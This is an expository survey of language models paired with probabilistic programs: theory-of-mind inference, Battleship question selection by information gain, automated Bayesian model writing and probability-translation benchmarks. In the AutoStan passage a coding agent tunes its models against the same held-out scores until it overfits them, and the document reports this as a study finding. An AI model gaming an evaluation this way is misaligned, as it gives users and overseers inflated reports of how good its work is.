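In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, AutoToM averaged 80.9% accuracy on five sets of questions about mental states. GPT-4o, the language model AutoToM used, scored 63.4% on its own. Agent models specified by hand scored 82.7%, so automating this step reduced accuracy only slightly. A user can see which variables the system chose, but the probabilities come from the language model, with no visible rule behind them. Zhang and colleagues report that these estimates can be inaccurate when several possible values are similar.

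Other systems divide the work differently. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), a language model sets the parameters of the agent model from a description, but the assumption that the agent is roughly rational stays fixed. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses separate models to supply a few alternatives the agent might have considered, and a symbolic model evaluates only those.

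These comparisons are weak evidence of how well current language models do unaided, because they tested models from early 2025 or before. Two papers from 2026 summarise earlier evidence. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* describes GPT-4's results on one benchmark as human-like on many tasks but far from consistent. According to *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, several studies found that language models represent changing beliefs internally, yet their behaviour remains brittle.

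### When people are less rational than the model

Inverse planning can infer the wrong goal when people make mistakes. If someone in the corridor turns left out of habit, the model treats the turn as evidence that they want the left gem. An assistant relying on the model may then confidently help with the wrong goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat β as uncertain, so that the assistant can learn how reliable a person's choices are and draw weaker conclusions from erratic behaviour. Suppose someone takes two steps left and one step right. If β is fixed at 1, the probability that they want the left gem is 0.88. If β is initially equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, the wandering suggests the lower value, and the probability falls to 0.65.

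Including beliefs helps too, because some apparent mistakes are sensible actions based on wrong information. Walking a long way to an empty box is reasonable for someone who expects to find a key in it.

Neither answer deals with systematic errors. β represents random slips, which are less probable the more they set the player back, so it doesn't describe a person who always takes the same detour or keeps forgetting that a key works only once. The experiments don't test such cases, because the researchers designed the players' moves themselves. When they measured how much time CLIPS saved, its partner was a simulated human who followed the kind of plan that CLIPS assumes.

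The ratings in the LaBToM study don't settle the matter either. The best-fitting β was about 2.8. In the corridor, that would mean one wrong step in almost 300. But the raters were watching someone else play, so this value reflects how rational they expected the player to be rather than how rational people are.

Another option is to replace the rational planner with a language model. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the model generates plausible human actions for each possible goal, and a robot compares them with what its partner did. These predictions could include common habits and mistakes, but a reader would have no explicit assumption like β to inspect or change.

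An assistant that is unsure what someone wants could also ask them. CLIPS cannot do this, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to future work because choosing a good question requires planning for what each answer might reveal.

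## Questions as programs in the game of Battleship

Choosing a good question requires working out what each possible answer would reveal. The board game Battleship is simple enough for a program to calculate this. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017), in *Question Asking as Program Generation*, treated players' questions as small programs that run on a board and return an answer. In later studies, language models write questions in English and translate them into such programs.

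In the collaborative version of the game, two players form a team. The Captain sees a grid of hidden tiles and on each turn either shoots at a tile or asks a question. The Spotter sees where all the ships are but may only answer "yes" or "no", so the Captain can't ask for every ship's coordinates. They aim to sink all the ships in as few shots as possible.

### From a question to a probability

"Is the red ship horizontal?" has exactly one answer on any given board. One can therefore write its meaning as a function f that takes a board s and returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". In Python, with 1 marking the red ship's tiles, the function could be

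```
def answer(board):
    rows, columns = np.where(board == 1)
    return len(set(rows)) == 1
```

The first line of the body finds the red tiles, and the second checks whether they all lie in one row.

The Spotter can run this function on the real board. The Captain can't see that board, but can run the same function on simulated ones. The world model places ships at random according to the rules, and the Captain keeps only boards that agree with the tiles revealed so far. If the function returns "yes" on 500 out of 1,000 such boards, the probability of "yes" is 0.5. More generally, it is

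p = Σ w_j · f(s_j),

where w_j is the weight of board j. The weights are equal at first and always add up to 1.

### Expected information gain

Uncertainty about the board is measured in bits, and ruling out half of a set of equally probable boards removes one bit. A question's expected information gain is the number of bits its answer will remove on average. For a yes-or-no question with a reliable answer, it is

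EIG = H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, either answer rules out half the boards, so the gain is 1 bit. At p = 0.1, a "yes" leaves a tenth of the boards and removes 3.32 bits of uncertainty, but this happens one time in ten. The more common "no" removes 0.15 bits. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits. If the answer is the same on all the simulated boards, the question is redundant and its gain is zero.

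A Spotter can misread the board or misunderstand the question. If an answer is wrong with probability ε, the formula becomes

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε).

The first term is the uncertainty about the Spotter's answer, and the second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from errors. If one answer in ten is wrong, a first question with p = 0.5 yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, the most any yes-or-no question can yield at that error rate. A question with p = 0.1 yields only 0.21 bits.

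The Captain also has to update more cautiously. Boards that agree with the answer keep 90% of their weight, the others keep 10%, and the weights are then rescaled. In the example, a "yes" raises the probability that the red ship is horizontal from 0.5 to 0.9. By the formula, asking the same question again would yield another 0.21 bits, because the model treats errors as independent. A Spotter who misunderstood the question the first time would probably misunderstand it again, so the real gain would be smaller.

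### Language models as question writers

In *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposed several questions about a partly revealed board and translated each one into a small formal language designed for Battleship. For example, "Is the red ship horizontal?" became `(== (orient Red) H)`. A program then calculated the expected information gain of each question and selected the one with the highest.

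They used 18 boards, each with 6 × 6 tiles and three ships, and compared the system's questions with 605 that 40 people had written for the same boards. This earlier version of the task allowed any one-word answer, so a question could yield more than 1 bit. For example, "How many tiles is the red ship?" yields up to 1.58 bits, because the length can be two, three or four. The average human question yielded 1.27 bits.

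| Candidates per question | CodeLlama-7b | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| 50 | 2.31 | 2.04 |

Both models did much worse than people with the first question they generated, but choosing the best of ten put them ahead of the human average. The best human question for each board was still better, at 3.61 bits on average. Many of the models' questions did not take the board into account. Among the questions that translated into working programs, 40% of CodeLlama's and 33% of GPT-4's were redundant, while 97% of the human questions were informative. Showing GPT-4 a picture of the board did not help.

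The similarity to human questions came partly from the prompt, which contained 30 human questions about other boards. Without them, GPT-4 reached only 0.92 bits even with 50 candidates, because it mostly asked whether a particular tile contained a ship.

Grand and colleagues counted a translation as valid if the program could be parsed, which doesn't guarantee that it matches the question. In one of their examples, "Is there a ship at 2E?" became (color 2E), which returns water, red, blue or purple. The system scored the question at 1.07 bits, more than any yes-or-no question can yield. The correct program would test whether the colour is not water. A mistranslation can thus make a question look better than it is, and a system that picks the highest score will tend to pick such questions.

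### Answering questions with Python

The follow-up study by Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, covered whole games. Each board had 8 × 8 tiles and four ships, and the Captain could ask up to 15 questions and take up to 40 shots. The study replaced the special-purpose language with Python, which made the programs easier for language models to write.

The researchers first recruited 42 people, who played 126 games in pairs. This produced 931 questions on whose correct answers the annotators agreed. The human Spotters had answered 92.5% of them correctly. Fifteen language models then answered the same questions, either directly or by writing a function and running it on the real board. Some of the results were:

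| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning, then a program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% | 82.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 62.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2% | 90.9% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 86.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| o3 | 92.8% | 91.4% |

Accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points on average across the 15 models. But of the three OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-5 and o4-mini hardly improved, and o3 did slightly worse.

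About four in ten questions depended on context or had no precise meaning, such as "Is red close to green?" People answered 91.9% of these correctly, compared with 92.8% of the simple questions. GPT-5 with a program got 98.0% of the simple questions right but only 88.2% of the others. No model matched people on the harder questions with any method.

### Choosing questions and shots

For the Captain's role, Grand and colleagues added three calculations to a language model, all based on weighted sample boards. The first identifies the most informative of up to ten proposed questions, and the second identifies the tile most likely to contain a ship. The third determines whether to ask or shoot by comparing the best shot available now with the best shot expected after a question.

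Suppose tile B3 has the highest probability of a hit, 0.40. A question about that area would raise it to 0.60 after a "yes" or lower it to 0.20 after a "no", with both answers equally likely. After a "no", the Captain would shoot at D6, which would then have a probability of 0.36. The expected chance of a hit after the question is therefore (0.60 + 0.36)/2 = 0.48. The system multiplies this by 0.95 as a discount for waiting, which gives 0.456. This is more than 0.40, so the Captain asks. The question helps only because the Captain can switch targets, since the average for B3 alone is still 0.40.

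Each Captain played 54 games. The targeting score combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Captain | Targeting score | Questions per game | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.35 |
| Most probable tile, no questions | 0.614 | 0 | – |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.24 |
| Llama with selected questions | 0.393 | 14.8 | 0.47 |
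| Llama with selected shots | 0.685 | 14.3 | 0.27 |
| Llama with all three calculations | 0.764 | 15.0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.450 | 14.1 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o with all three calculations | 0.782 | 15.0 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.47 |

Selecting questions by calculation nearly doubled the information Llama's questions yielded but barely improved its game, because Llama could not turn the answers into good shots. Selecting its shots by calculation helped far more. GPT-5 already chose good questions and shots without these calculations, and adding both raised its score only from 0.716 to 0.722.

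Grand and colleagues also compared games on the same board after the fact, counting the Captain who sank all the ships in fewer shots as the winner. Llama alone won 8% of its comparisons with people and none with GPT-5. With all three calculations, it won 82% against people and 67% against GPT-5. Its tokens for the 54 games cost $1.44, about 1% of the $143.83 for GPT-5.

Beating the human participants is a modest achievement, because a simple program that asked no questions and always shot at the most probable tile did as well as they did. The participants were recruited online and needed no experience with the game. In *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (MIT News, 2026), Valerio Pepe, one of the researchers, said that expert players are still hard for every model to beat. GPT-5 was also the Spotter for all the artificial Captains, while human Captains relied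 on a human partner who made slightly more mistakes. Llama's $1.44 does not include GPT-5's work as Spotter, so the whole system costs more than 1% of GPT-5's cost.

The researchers repeated the experiment with *Guess Who?*, a game of identifying a character from yes-or-no questions about their appearance. There were 100 characters, and players had eight questions and one guess. Seven perfect questions would be enough, since seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 characters. Selecting questions and guesses by calculation raised Llama's success rate from 30% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%. But a language model judged which characters fitted each answer itself instead of writing a program to do it. The result therefore supports choosing questions by expected information gain, but provides no evidence about translating language into code.

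### Why Battleship makes translations easy to check

Battleship's rules define every possible board, and most questions are clearly true or false on each one, so translation errors are easy to expose. One program that Grand and colleagues print is supposed to check for undiscovered ship parts in row E, but it looks at column 5. A board with a hidden ship in row E and nothing in column 5 would reveal the mistake. Another program should determine whether a remaining horizontal ship is in row C or E, but it only checks whether any horizontal ship remains.

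The accuracy figures compare a program's answer with the correct one on a single board, so they do not include this kind of test. A wrong program can pass by luck, just as "the fourth prime number" gives the right answer in Liang's example. GPT-5's 94.0% therefore probably overstates how many of its programs were correct. Undetected errors matter more to the Captain than to the Spotter, because the Captain's calculations depend on the program's output on every sampled board.

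Even in this game, the program written for a question doesn't always match how people understand it. One Captain asked whether there was a ship "on or before c6 or d6". The Spotter said yes, apparently thinking of A2, and the Captain wasted several shots and accused the Spotter of lying. A language model's program for this question checks only rows C and D. If a Captain had relied on it, the Spotter's "yes" would have multiplied the odds of a hidden ship in that area by nine. In another game, a Spotter's false answer about the orange ship led the Captain to hit the green one. Grand and colleagues suggest estimating each Spotter's reliability instead of assuming a fixed error rate.

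### What may not carry over to open settings

Battleship's main advantage is a correct world model, which the researchers wrote by hand from the rules. The model can generate any legal board, though each calculation uses only a sample because there are about a billion. In medical diagnosis, by contrast, the list of possible illnesses may be incomplete. If the true illness is missing, no answer can raise its probability, and the system may choose questions that distinguish well between the wrong candidates. Yuanqi Du, a chemistry researcher not involved in the study, told Scientific American in *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better* (2026) that understanding the whole space of hypotheses is the hardest part. Grand and colleagues suggest having a language model write the world model, as in the Model Olympics experiments, but that would bring back the errors found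 there.

Sometimes nobody can list the possibilities. In *SeekerGym* (2026), an agent searches for missing passages of a document. Keeping a probability for every combination of passages is intractable, so the agent estimates only how complete its information is.

Two other papers train a language model to gather information well, so that it doesn't need a separate calculation at every turn. Their results differ on whether the skill transfers. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports improvements in unseen domains and on a different information-gathering task. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), which trains models to imitate a Bayesian agent, found no transfer to tasks left out of training.

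Information gain is also an imperfect measure of a question's value because it counts every bit equally, whether or not the answer would change what anyone does. *Game of Thought* (2026) selects questions for their worst-case performance, which can matter more than the average when a long search has serious consequences. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether an agent asks people for the facts that would change a decision. It calculates a question's value by turning each decision into an optimization problem with a known solution, so it too requires someone to specify the situation fully in advance.

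## Statistical models written from an informal description

The researchers could write the Battleship world model from the game's rules. Someone with a table of measurements usually has no such rules to work from and may not know how to write a statistical model. In several systems, the user describes the data and the question in ordinary language, and a language model writes the program. These problems come with a dataset, unlike the sports stories of the Model Olympics, so one can check how well each program fits the data.

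### Weighting many candidate programs

Language models write good statistical programs on some attempts and bad ones on others, but it is easy to ask for a thousand attempts. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, runs inference in every program that works and averages the answers, giving more weight to programs that predicted the data better. Let t be the user's text, x the data, z the quantity the user wants to know, and m a candidate program. The answer is

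p(z | x, t) = Σ p(m | x, t) · p(z | x, m), where p(m | x, t) ∝ p(m | t) · p(x | m).

Here p(z | x, m) is the posterior from a single program, and p(m | x, t) is that program's weight. The probability that the language model writes this program given the text is p(m | t), which serves as a prior over programs. The marginal likelihood p(x | m) is the probability the program assigns to the data, averaged over everything the program leaves uncertain. It is the same quantity as the denominator p(Y) in Bayes' rule.

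Suppose there are only two possible programs, and the language model prefers A.

| Program | Prior | Probability of the data | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.0030 | 0.81 |

If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.4 under A and 0.7 under B, the combined answer is 0.19 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 0.7 = 0.64. Using only the priors as weights would give 0.49.

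In practice, nobody can list every possible program, and some companies don't reveal the probabilities their models assign. Sampling avoids both problems. Of ten sampled programs, about seven will be copies of A and three will be copies of B. The number of copies already reflects the prior, so each copy is weighted only by the probability of the data. The weights total 0.007 for A and 0.03 for B, which are again shares of 0.19 and 0.81.

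### Will it rain tomorrow?

In Domke's simplest test, a user has recorded whether it rained on each of 22 days, suspects "some kind of pattern", and wants a prediction for the next day. It rained on eight days, including the last three, and both wet and dry days came in runs. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 1,024 Stan programs.

Many of the programs treat the days as independent. With a uniform prior on the chance of rain, such a program predicts rain with probability (8 + 1)/(22 + 2) = 0.375. Other programs let the chance depend on the previous day's weather. Seven of the rainy days have a recorded next day, and five of those were also rainy, so such a program predicts rain after a rainy day with probability (5 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 0.67.

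These programs are simple enough to work out the marginal likelihoods by hand:

- Independent days: 8! · 14! / 23! ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷
- Dependence on the previous day: ½ · (5! · 2! / 8!) · (2! · 12! / 15!) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁶

In the second line, the ½ is for the first day, and the two brackets cover the days after rain and the days after dry weather. The data are about 16 times as probable under dependence, so averaging one copy of each program gives 0.65.

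In the experiment, weighting every sampled program equally gave an average of 0.573. The weighted average was 0.793, because one program that lets the chance of rain drift from day to day received nearly all the weight.

### Approximations behind the weights

Stan drew samples from each program's posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The marginal likelihood is hard to estimate from such samples, so Domke calculated a lower bound on its logarithm instead. The gap between this bound and the true value changes the programs' weights only if it differs from one program to another.

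The number of sampled programs matters too. With N programs and exact inference, the variance of the estimated answer is at most roughly

(δ² / N) · (1 + χ²),

where δ is the largest amount by which any program's answer differs from the correct average, and χ² measures how far the correct weights are from the language model's own preferences. Suppose the language model writes a certain program once in 1,000 attempts, but the program deserves nearly all the weight. Then 1 + χ² is about 1,000, and a sample of 1,000 programs guarantees almost nothing. The rain result looks like such a case, since a second batch of programs might not include the winner.

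Another reason for caution is that the user's description largely determines the answer in a coin-flipping problem where the data are weak evidence, 14 heads in 20 flips. The user describes the coin as fresh from the US Mint, apparently standard, or visibly bent, and the posteriors differ as these descriptions suggest they should. The most common program for the Mint coin estimates a chance of heads of about 0.50, and a typical program for the bent coin estimates 0.69.

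For the apparently standard coin, seven programs with a uniform prior received a weight of about 0.1 each, and seven with a normal prior (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1) received about 0.03 each. But the exact marginal likelihoods are 0.048 for the uniform prior and 0.057 for the normal one, so each program with the normal prior should have received slightly more weight than each program with the uniform prior.

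A likely explanation is that Stan's usual notation for distributions omits constant factors. The omission is harmless within one program, where the factors cancel, but it can distort comparisons between programs. The omitted factor for this normal prior is about 4, which matches the discrepancy. Domke mentions only a related problem, which is that Stan does not rescale a distribution when a program cuts it off at a limit.

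Omitting the constants favours programs with very wide distributions. The winning rain program contains 21 random disturbances from a wide distribution, and leaving out their constants would multiply its weight by about 31 for each disturbance. Its dominance, and the answer of 0.793, may therefore be an artefact. The omission may also have affected a problem about a politician's approval rating. The program that received nearly all the weight gives daily changes in approval a standard deviation of 10 points, while a lower-scoring program uses 5. A reader of the winning program can at least see that 10 points a day is implausible.

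Domke found that the weighted average had no obvious advantage over a flat average for the approval ratings or for a problem about temperatures in several cities, but it was clearly better for estimating how much gold there is along a rod from 150 yes-or-no tests. That problem was also the hardest to translate. Only 71 of 16,384 programs ran with the larger dataset, and one of them received almost all the weight. Running inference separately in every program takes a lot of computation, so the method is practical only for fairly small problems.

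### Criticising and rewriting a program

A system can also use its earlier attempts to improve later ones, instead of averaging independent attempts. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) automates the cycle statisticians call Box's loop, after George Box. GPT-4 V proposes several programs in PyMC, which fits them to the data. A language model acting as critic then receives the best programs, their scores, and the means and variances of the data they predict, and writes advice for the next round. The next prompt also includes the best programs as examples.

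The score estimates how well a program predicts data it has not seen. In principle, one omits each observation in turn, fits the program to the rest, and takes the logarithm of the probability density that the fitted program gives to the omitted observation. The sum of these logarithms is the expected log predictive density (ELPD), and higher is better. A standard approximation avoids refitting the program for every observation.

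Li and colleagues used four real datasets for which experts had already written programs. They also created simulated versions, with and without the descriptions and column names, for a total of 12 comparisons. The system did not score significantly worse than the experts in nine of them.

The descriptions did not always help. For yearly counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura from 1964 to 2003, the system chose logistic growth, a textbook curve for populations that rise towards a limit. This curve cannot represent the decline at the start of the period. Its program scored −173.1 and the expert's −142.2, so the expert's program gave each count about twice the probability density on average. When the researchers removed the labels from simulated falcon data, the system chose a flexible polynomial and scored nearly as well as the expert's program.

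With data on deaths after heart surgery in 12 hospitals, removing the labels had the opposite effect. The system no longer treated the data as coming from a group of similar hospitals, fitted a curve instead, and scored −63.7 against the expert's −39.8. The description thus supplies information missing from the numbers, but it can also lead the system to a familiar model that fits badly. In the falcon case, the poor score revealed the problem, but the critic did not lead the system to a better program.

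### Using inference diagnostics as a check

A score is trustworthy only if inference worked. Kanda (2026) explains the usual diagnostics in *LLM-based Efficient Exploration for Probabilistic Program Synthesis with RefineStat*. A chain is one independent run of the sampler. The R-hat statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and is close to 1 if they have all explored the same region. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give estimates as precise as those from the correlated draws in the chains. A divergence is a warning that the sampler's numerical calculation has gone wrong.

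*RefineStat* uses these diagnostics to get working programs from language models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also checks each statement as the language model writes it. The distribution must exist in PyMC, its parameters must have valid names, types and values, and every variable must be defined before it is used. For example, a small model may write "sd" for a standard deviation, which PyMC calls "sigma". The system discards only the faulty fragment and generates a new one.

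Once the program is complete, the system runs inference and applies seven checks. These include an R-hat of at most 1.05, an effective sample size of at least 400 for the central part of the posterior, and no divergences. A program passes if it meets at least five of the seven. Otherwise, the language model rewrites the likelihood up to twice before it rewrites the prior. The search ends after four acceptable programs or 100 rejections and returns the program with the highest ELPD.

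About 11% of the programs ran when the small models wrote freely, compared with 21% when their output had to follow Python's grammar and about 50% when all the checks were applied during writing. The following table compares the ELPD of the final programs.

| Dataset | Expert | *RefineStat*, 7B model | Li and colleagues, GPT-4 V | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test coaching in eight schools | −30.7 | −30.7 | −30.4 | −30.7 |
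| Ages and lengths of dugongs (sea mammals) | 22.4 | 8.4 | 23.4 | 22.8 |
| Peregrine falcons | −112.6 | −114.3 | −173.1 | −133.3 |
| Heart surgery | −39.7 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −38.7 |
| Simulated counts | −26.5 | −23.4 | – | −35.0 |

The small model came close to or beat the expert on three datasets. It was clearly worse on the dugongs, by a difference equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 in probability density for each of the 27 animals. The comparison with GPT-4 V is rough because the figures come from two studies, and even the expert's score for the falcons differs between them (−112.6 and −142.2).

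A program can have good diagnostics and still be a bad model. On the simulated counts, Llama-3-8B with the checks wrote a program for which inference worked, with an R-hat of 1.00, but the program predicted the data very badly, scoring −152.3. One program it wrote without the checks scored −21.6, but that score was meaningless because the R-hat was 4.13 and there were 1,634 divergences.

An error in the code can also go unnoticed. *RefineStat* gives the example of a program that uses a variance where PyMC expects a standard deviation. The name, type and range are all valid, so the program passes the checks made while it is being written, and the sampler may also run smoothly.

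### Optimising against the same test data

More recent language models need less supporting software. In *AutoStan*, Dürr (2026) gave a general coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a short description of each dataset and 56 lines of general instructions. The agent writes a Stan program, runs it, and decides whether to keep each change by looking at the diagnostics and the average negative log density of held-out data, where lower is better.

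One dataset follows a wavy curve, with noise that varies along it and a few extreme outliers. The agent's first model, a straight line, scored 2.16. Switching to a curve and a distribution that tolerates outliers lowered the score to 1.32. After 11 revisions it reached 1.23, slightly better than the 1.25 of TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions but gives the user no model to read. The true process, which the agent never saw, scores 1.14. When one version mixed two components that could swap roles, R-hat rose to 1.52, and the agent fixed this by setting one component's spread to a constant.

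The agent could not open the held-out data, but it saw the score after every change, so it could adapt to chance features of those data. On one dataset, its final program scored 1.401, better than the 1.404 of the process that generated the data. On another, it added a bend to straight lines and scored 1.274, worse than the 1.263 of the true process, which has no bend. Dürr attributes both results to repeated use of the same test data and suggests cross-validation or changing the test set periodically.

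The bend also shows how a readable program can mislead. The program predicts well and its assumption is clear, but the assumption is false. A scientist who reads the program may look for a real threshold where the line changes direction.

### What the data cannot correct

Data can lower the weight of a program that fits badly, such as the one with independent days in the rain problem, but they don't show whether a program answers the right question. Suppose the last lines of the program that uses the previous day's weather mistakenly base tomorrow's forecast on the chance of rain after a dry day. The prediction falls from 0.67 to 3/16, or about 0.19, but the marginal likelihood stays the same, because the mistake affects only what the program reports and not the probability of the 22 recorded days. A weighted average would therefore give the faulty program the same weight as a correct one,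 and a loop that selects for fit would not favor the correct one.

Data also cannot distinguish between programs that give them the same probability. Suppose a dataset records how much coffee people drink and how long they sleep. In one program coffee shortens sleep, and in another short sleep leads people to drink more coffee. With suitable priors, both assign the same probability to any such dataset. If the language model wrote them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, those remain their weights however much data of this kind the user collects. Only the first program implies that people would sleep longer if they gave up coffee, so an experiment that changes how much coffee people drink could show which program is right.

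The weights are also only relative. In the example with programs A and B, dividing both probabilities of the data by 1,000 leaves the weights at 0.19 and 0.81. Even if every candidate is bad, the least bad one still gets the largest weight. Comparing the data that a program predicts with the real data can reveal a bad fit. Li and colleagues' critic makes a simple version of this comparison, while *RefineStat* leaves it out because it often requires human judgment.

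*AI4BayesCode* (2026) provides a benchmark that pairs a description of each model with a script for generating data and, in nearly all cases, a reference program. These materials can be used to compare programs directly with their descriptions.

### Reading one program or a thousand

A weighted average is easy to interpret when one program has nearly all the weight. In the Mint coin example, several hundred programs had a weight of about 0.003 each, but they were nearly identical, so a reader could group them and examine one. When the programs differ in structure, the average answer may not follow from any single set of assumptions. In the two-program example, neither A nor B gives a 0.64 chance of rain. A reader can recalculate that answer from the two forecasts and their weights, but has to understand both programs to know why it is 0.64.

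If a loop returns only one program, the reader avoids this work but can't see how much the answer depends on the choice of program. One compromise would be to show the few programs with most of the weight, and the answer each one gives. The choice matters little if the answers agree, and if they differ, the reader knows which assumptions to examine.

A single program can contain parts that nobody can read. Li and colleagues asked their system to improve a model of predators and prey while keeping it interpretable to an ecologist. In one result, an equation familiar to ecologists includes a neural network that sets the "handling time", which is how long a predator spends on each catch. The rule inside the network is not familiar to them. The experiment measured prediction error, not whether ecologists understood the model.

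Dürr suggests that users who don't read Stan could ask the agent to explain its program in words. This would help them follow the model, but they would have to trust a second translation, from code back into language, that they couldn't check.

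## Probability problems with known answers: how often is the translation right?

Mistranslations are hard to count when nobody knows what the correct program would have returned. Some researchers therefore start with a small probability model, describe it in English and ask a language model a question about it. They can calculate the correct answer from the probability model and count how often each method produces it.

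### From a medical text to a ProbLog program

In *QUITE*, Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2024) work through a problem about gallstones. In a group of patients, 15.31% have gallstones. Flatulence occurs in 39.25% of the patients with gallstones and 43.07% of the others. The level of amylase, a digestive enzyme, is in the highest of three ranges for 1.87% of the patients with gallstones and 1.01% of the others. If a patient has flatulence, how probable is it that their amylase level is in the highest range?

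Slightly shortened, the ProbLog program is

```
% world model
0.1531::gallstones.
0.3925::flatulence :- gallstones.
0.4307::flatulence :- not gallstones.
0.9346::amylase(normal); 0.0467::amylase(raised);
    0.0187::amylase(very_high) :- gallstones.
0.9730::amylase(normal); 0.0169::amylase(raised);
    0.0101::amylase(very_high) :- not gallstones.

% condition statement
evidence(flatulence, true).

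% query
query(amylase(very_high)).
```

The number before "::" is a probability, ":-" means "if", and semicolons separate alternatives of which only one can be true. ProbLog adds up the cases with and without gallstones:

(0.1531 · 0.3925 · 0.0187 + 0.8469 · 0.4307 · 0.0101) / (0.1531 · 0.3925 + 0.8469 · 0.4307) = 0.0113.

The answer is 1.13%. Small changes to the program show what different translation errors would do:

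| Change to the program | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13% |
| The condition statement is missing | 1.14% |
| The two amylase rules have swapped conditions | 1.75% |
| The condition and the query have changed places | 42.1% |
| The condition uses the word "gas", which no rule defines | Error message |

Only the last mistake stops the program. The mistake above it is to confuse the probability of high amylase given flatulence with the probability of flatulence given high amylase. The missing condition barely changes the result because flatulence is such weak evidence about gallstones, but the same omission could change the result of another problem a lot.

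### BLInD: two to ten coloured events

*Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) introduces the BLInD dataset. Its problems concern events with names such as "purple event", so a model cannot rely on world knowledge. A program generated networks of two to ten events, assigned random probabilities and described the networks with fixed sentence templates. Each event depends directly on at most one other. Every question requires information about all the events in its network. An answer counts as correct if it is within one percentage point of the true value.

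The researchers compared five methods on 900 problems, 100 of each size. A model could answer directly, explain its reasoning first, or write ordinary Python arithmetic, a Python simulation or a ProbLog program. The simulation used rejection sampling with a million runs. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and all except those for direct answers are for prompts with three worked examples.

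| Method | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 | GPT-4, two events | GPT-4, ten events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7 | 8 | 14 | 44 | 2 |
| Written reasoning | 12 | 22 | 29 | 78 | 7 |
| Python arithmetic | 19 | 40 | 48 | 100 | 7 |
| Python simulation | 46 | 87 | 94 | 100 | 88 |
| ProbLog | 62 | 89 | 98 | 99 | 96 |

GPT-4 had no trouble reading the text. It made no mistakes at any problem size when it only had to list the probabilities or say which events depended on which. But with ten events, it almost never reached the right answer by written reasoning.

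Python arithmetic didn't help with ten events either. Python calculates correctly, but the language model still has to work out what to calculate. For the gallstone question, it would have to derive the long fraction above. In ProbLog, it only has to transcribe what the text says, and the inference algorithm works out the rest. The improvement therefore came from leaving the inference to a separate algorithm.

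Transcription still gets harder as the problem grows. A text about ten events contains 38 probabilities. A translator that gets each one right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 38 right only 68% of the time. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's 96% would correspond to about one mistake per thousand probabilities. That is impressive, but the templates made every statement easy to recognise.

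Nafar and colleagues also tried 100 questions from an adapted version of CLADDER, a dataset with more natural descriptions of up to four variables. GPT-4 got 97% right with ProbLog and about 65% with written reasoning. The researchers conclude that the number of variables and the depth of the reasoning matter more than how natural the language sounds.

### QUITE: published models in everyday words

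QUITE tests this on harder text. Schrader and colleagues took published probability models from fields such as medicine, car insurance and weather forecasting, and divided them into 30 smaller networks. Many variables have more than two possible values, and some depend on up to three others. A language model, Mixtral, wrote most of the descriptions, and the first author spent months checking them. The test set has 230 questions about ten networks, with an average of 27 statements per network.

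They trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to translate the statements into ProbLog, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to do the same without special training. The figures are percentages of the test questions.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct answer | 36.7 | 57.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, guided reasoning | 37.1 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, ProbLog | 19.2 | 4.8 | 76.1 |
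| Mistral-7B trained to answer | 21.5 | 78.5 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B trained to write ProbLog | 54.5 | 16.9 | 28.6 |
| The same, with a correct world model supplied | 87.3 | 5.8 | 6.9 |

The trained translator did best and was the only system that coped with questions that require reasoning from effects back to causes. Most of its failures came from translating the long world model. When it was given a correct world model and had to translate only the observations and the question, it still failed on about one question in eight.

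GPT-4 scored 98% on BLInD but 19% on QUITE, where three quarters of its programs produced no valid answer. For BLInD, Nafar and colleagues had included three examples that covered the necessary ProbLog syntax, while Schrader and colleagues included none for QUITE. The texts and the versions of GPT-4 also differed, so the two scores don't show how much harder natural language is to translate.

When the programs returned an answer, GPT-4's were right 80% of the time and the trained translator's 76%, compared with 39% for GPT-4's direct answers. The programs may have done better partly because the ones that returned an answer were for easier problems.

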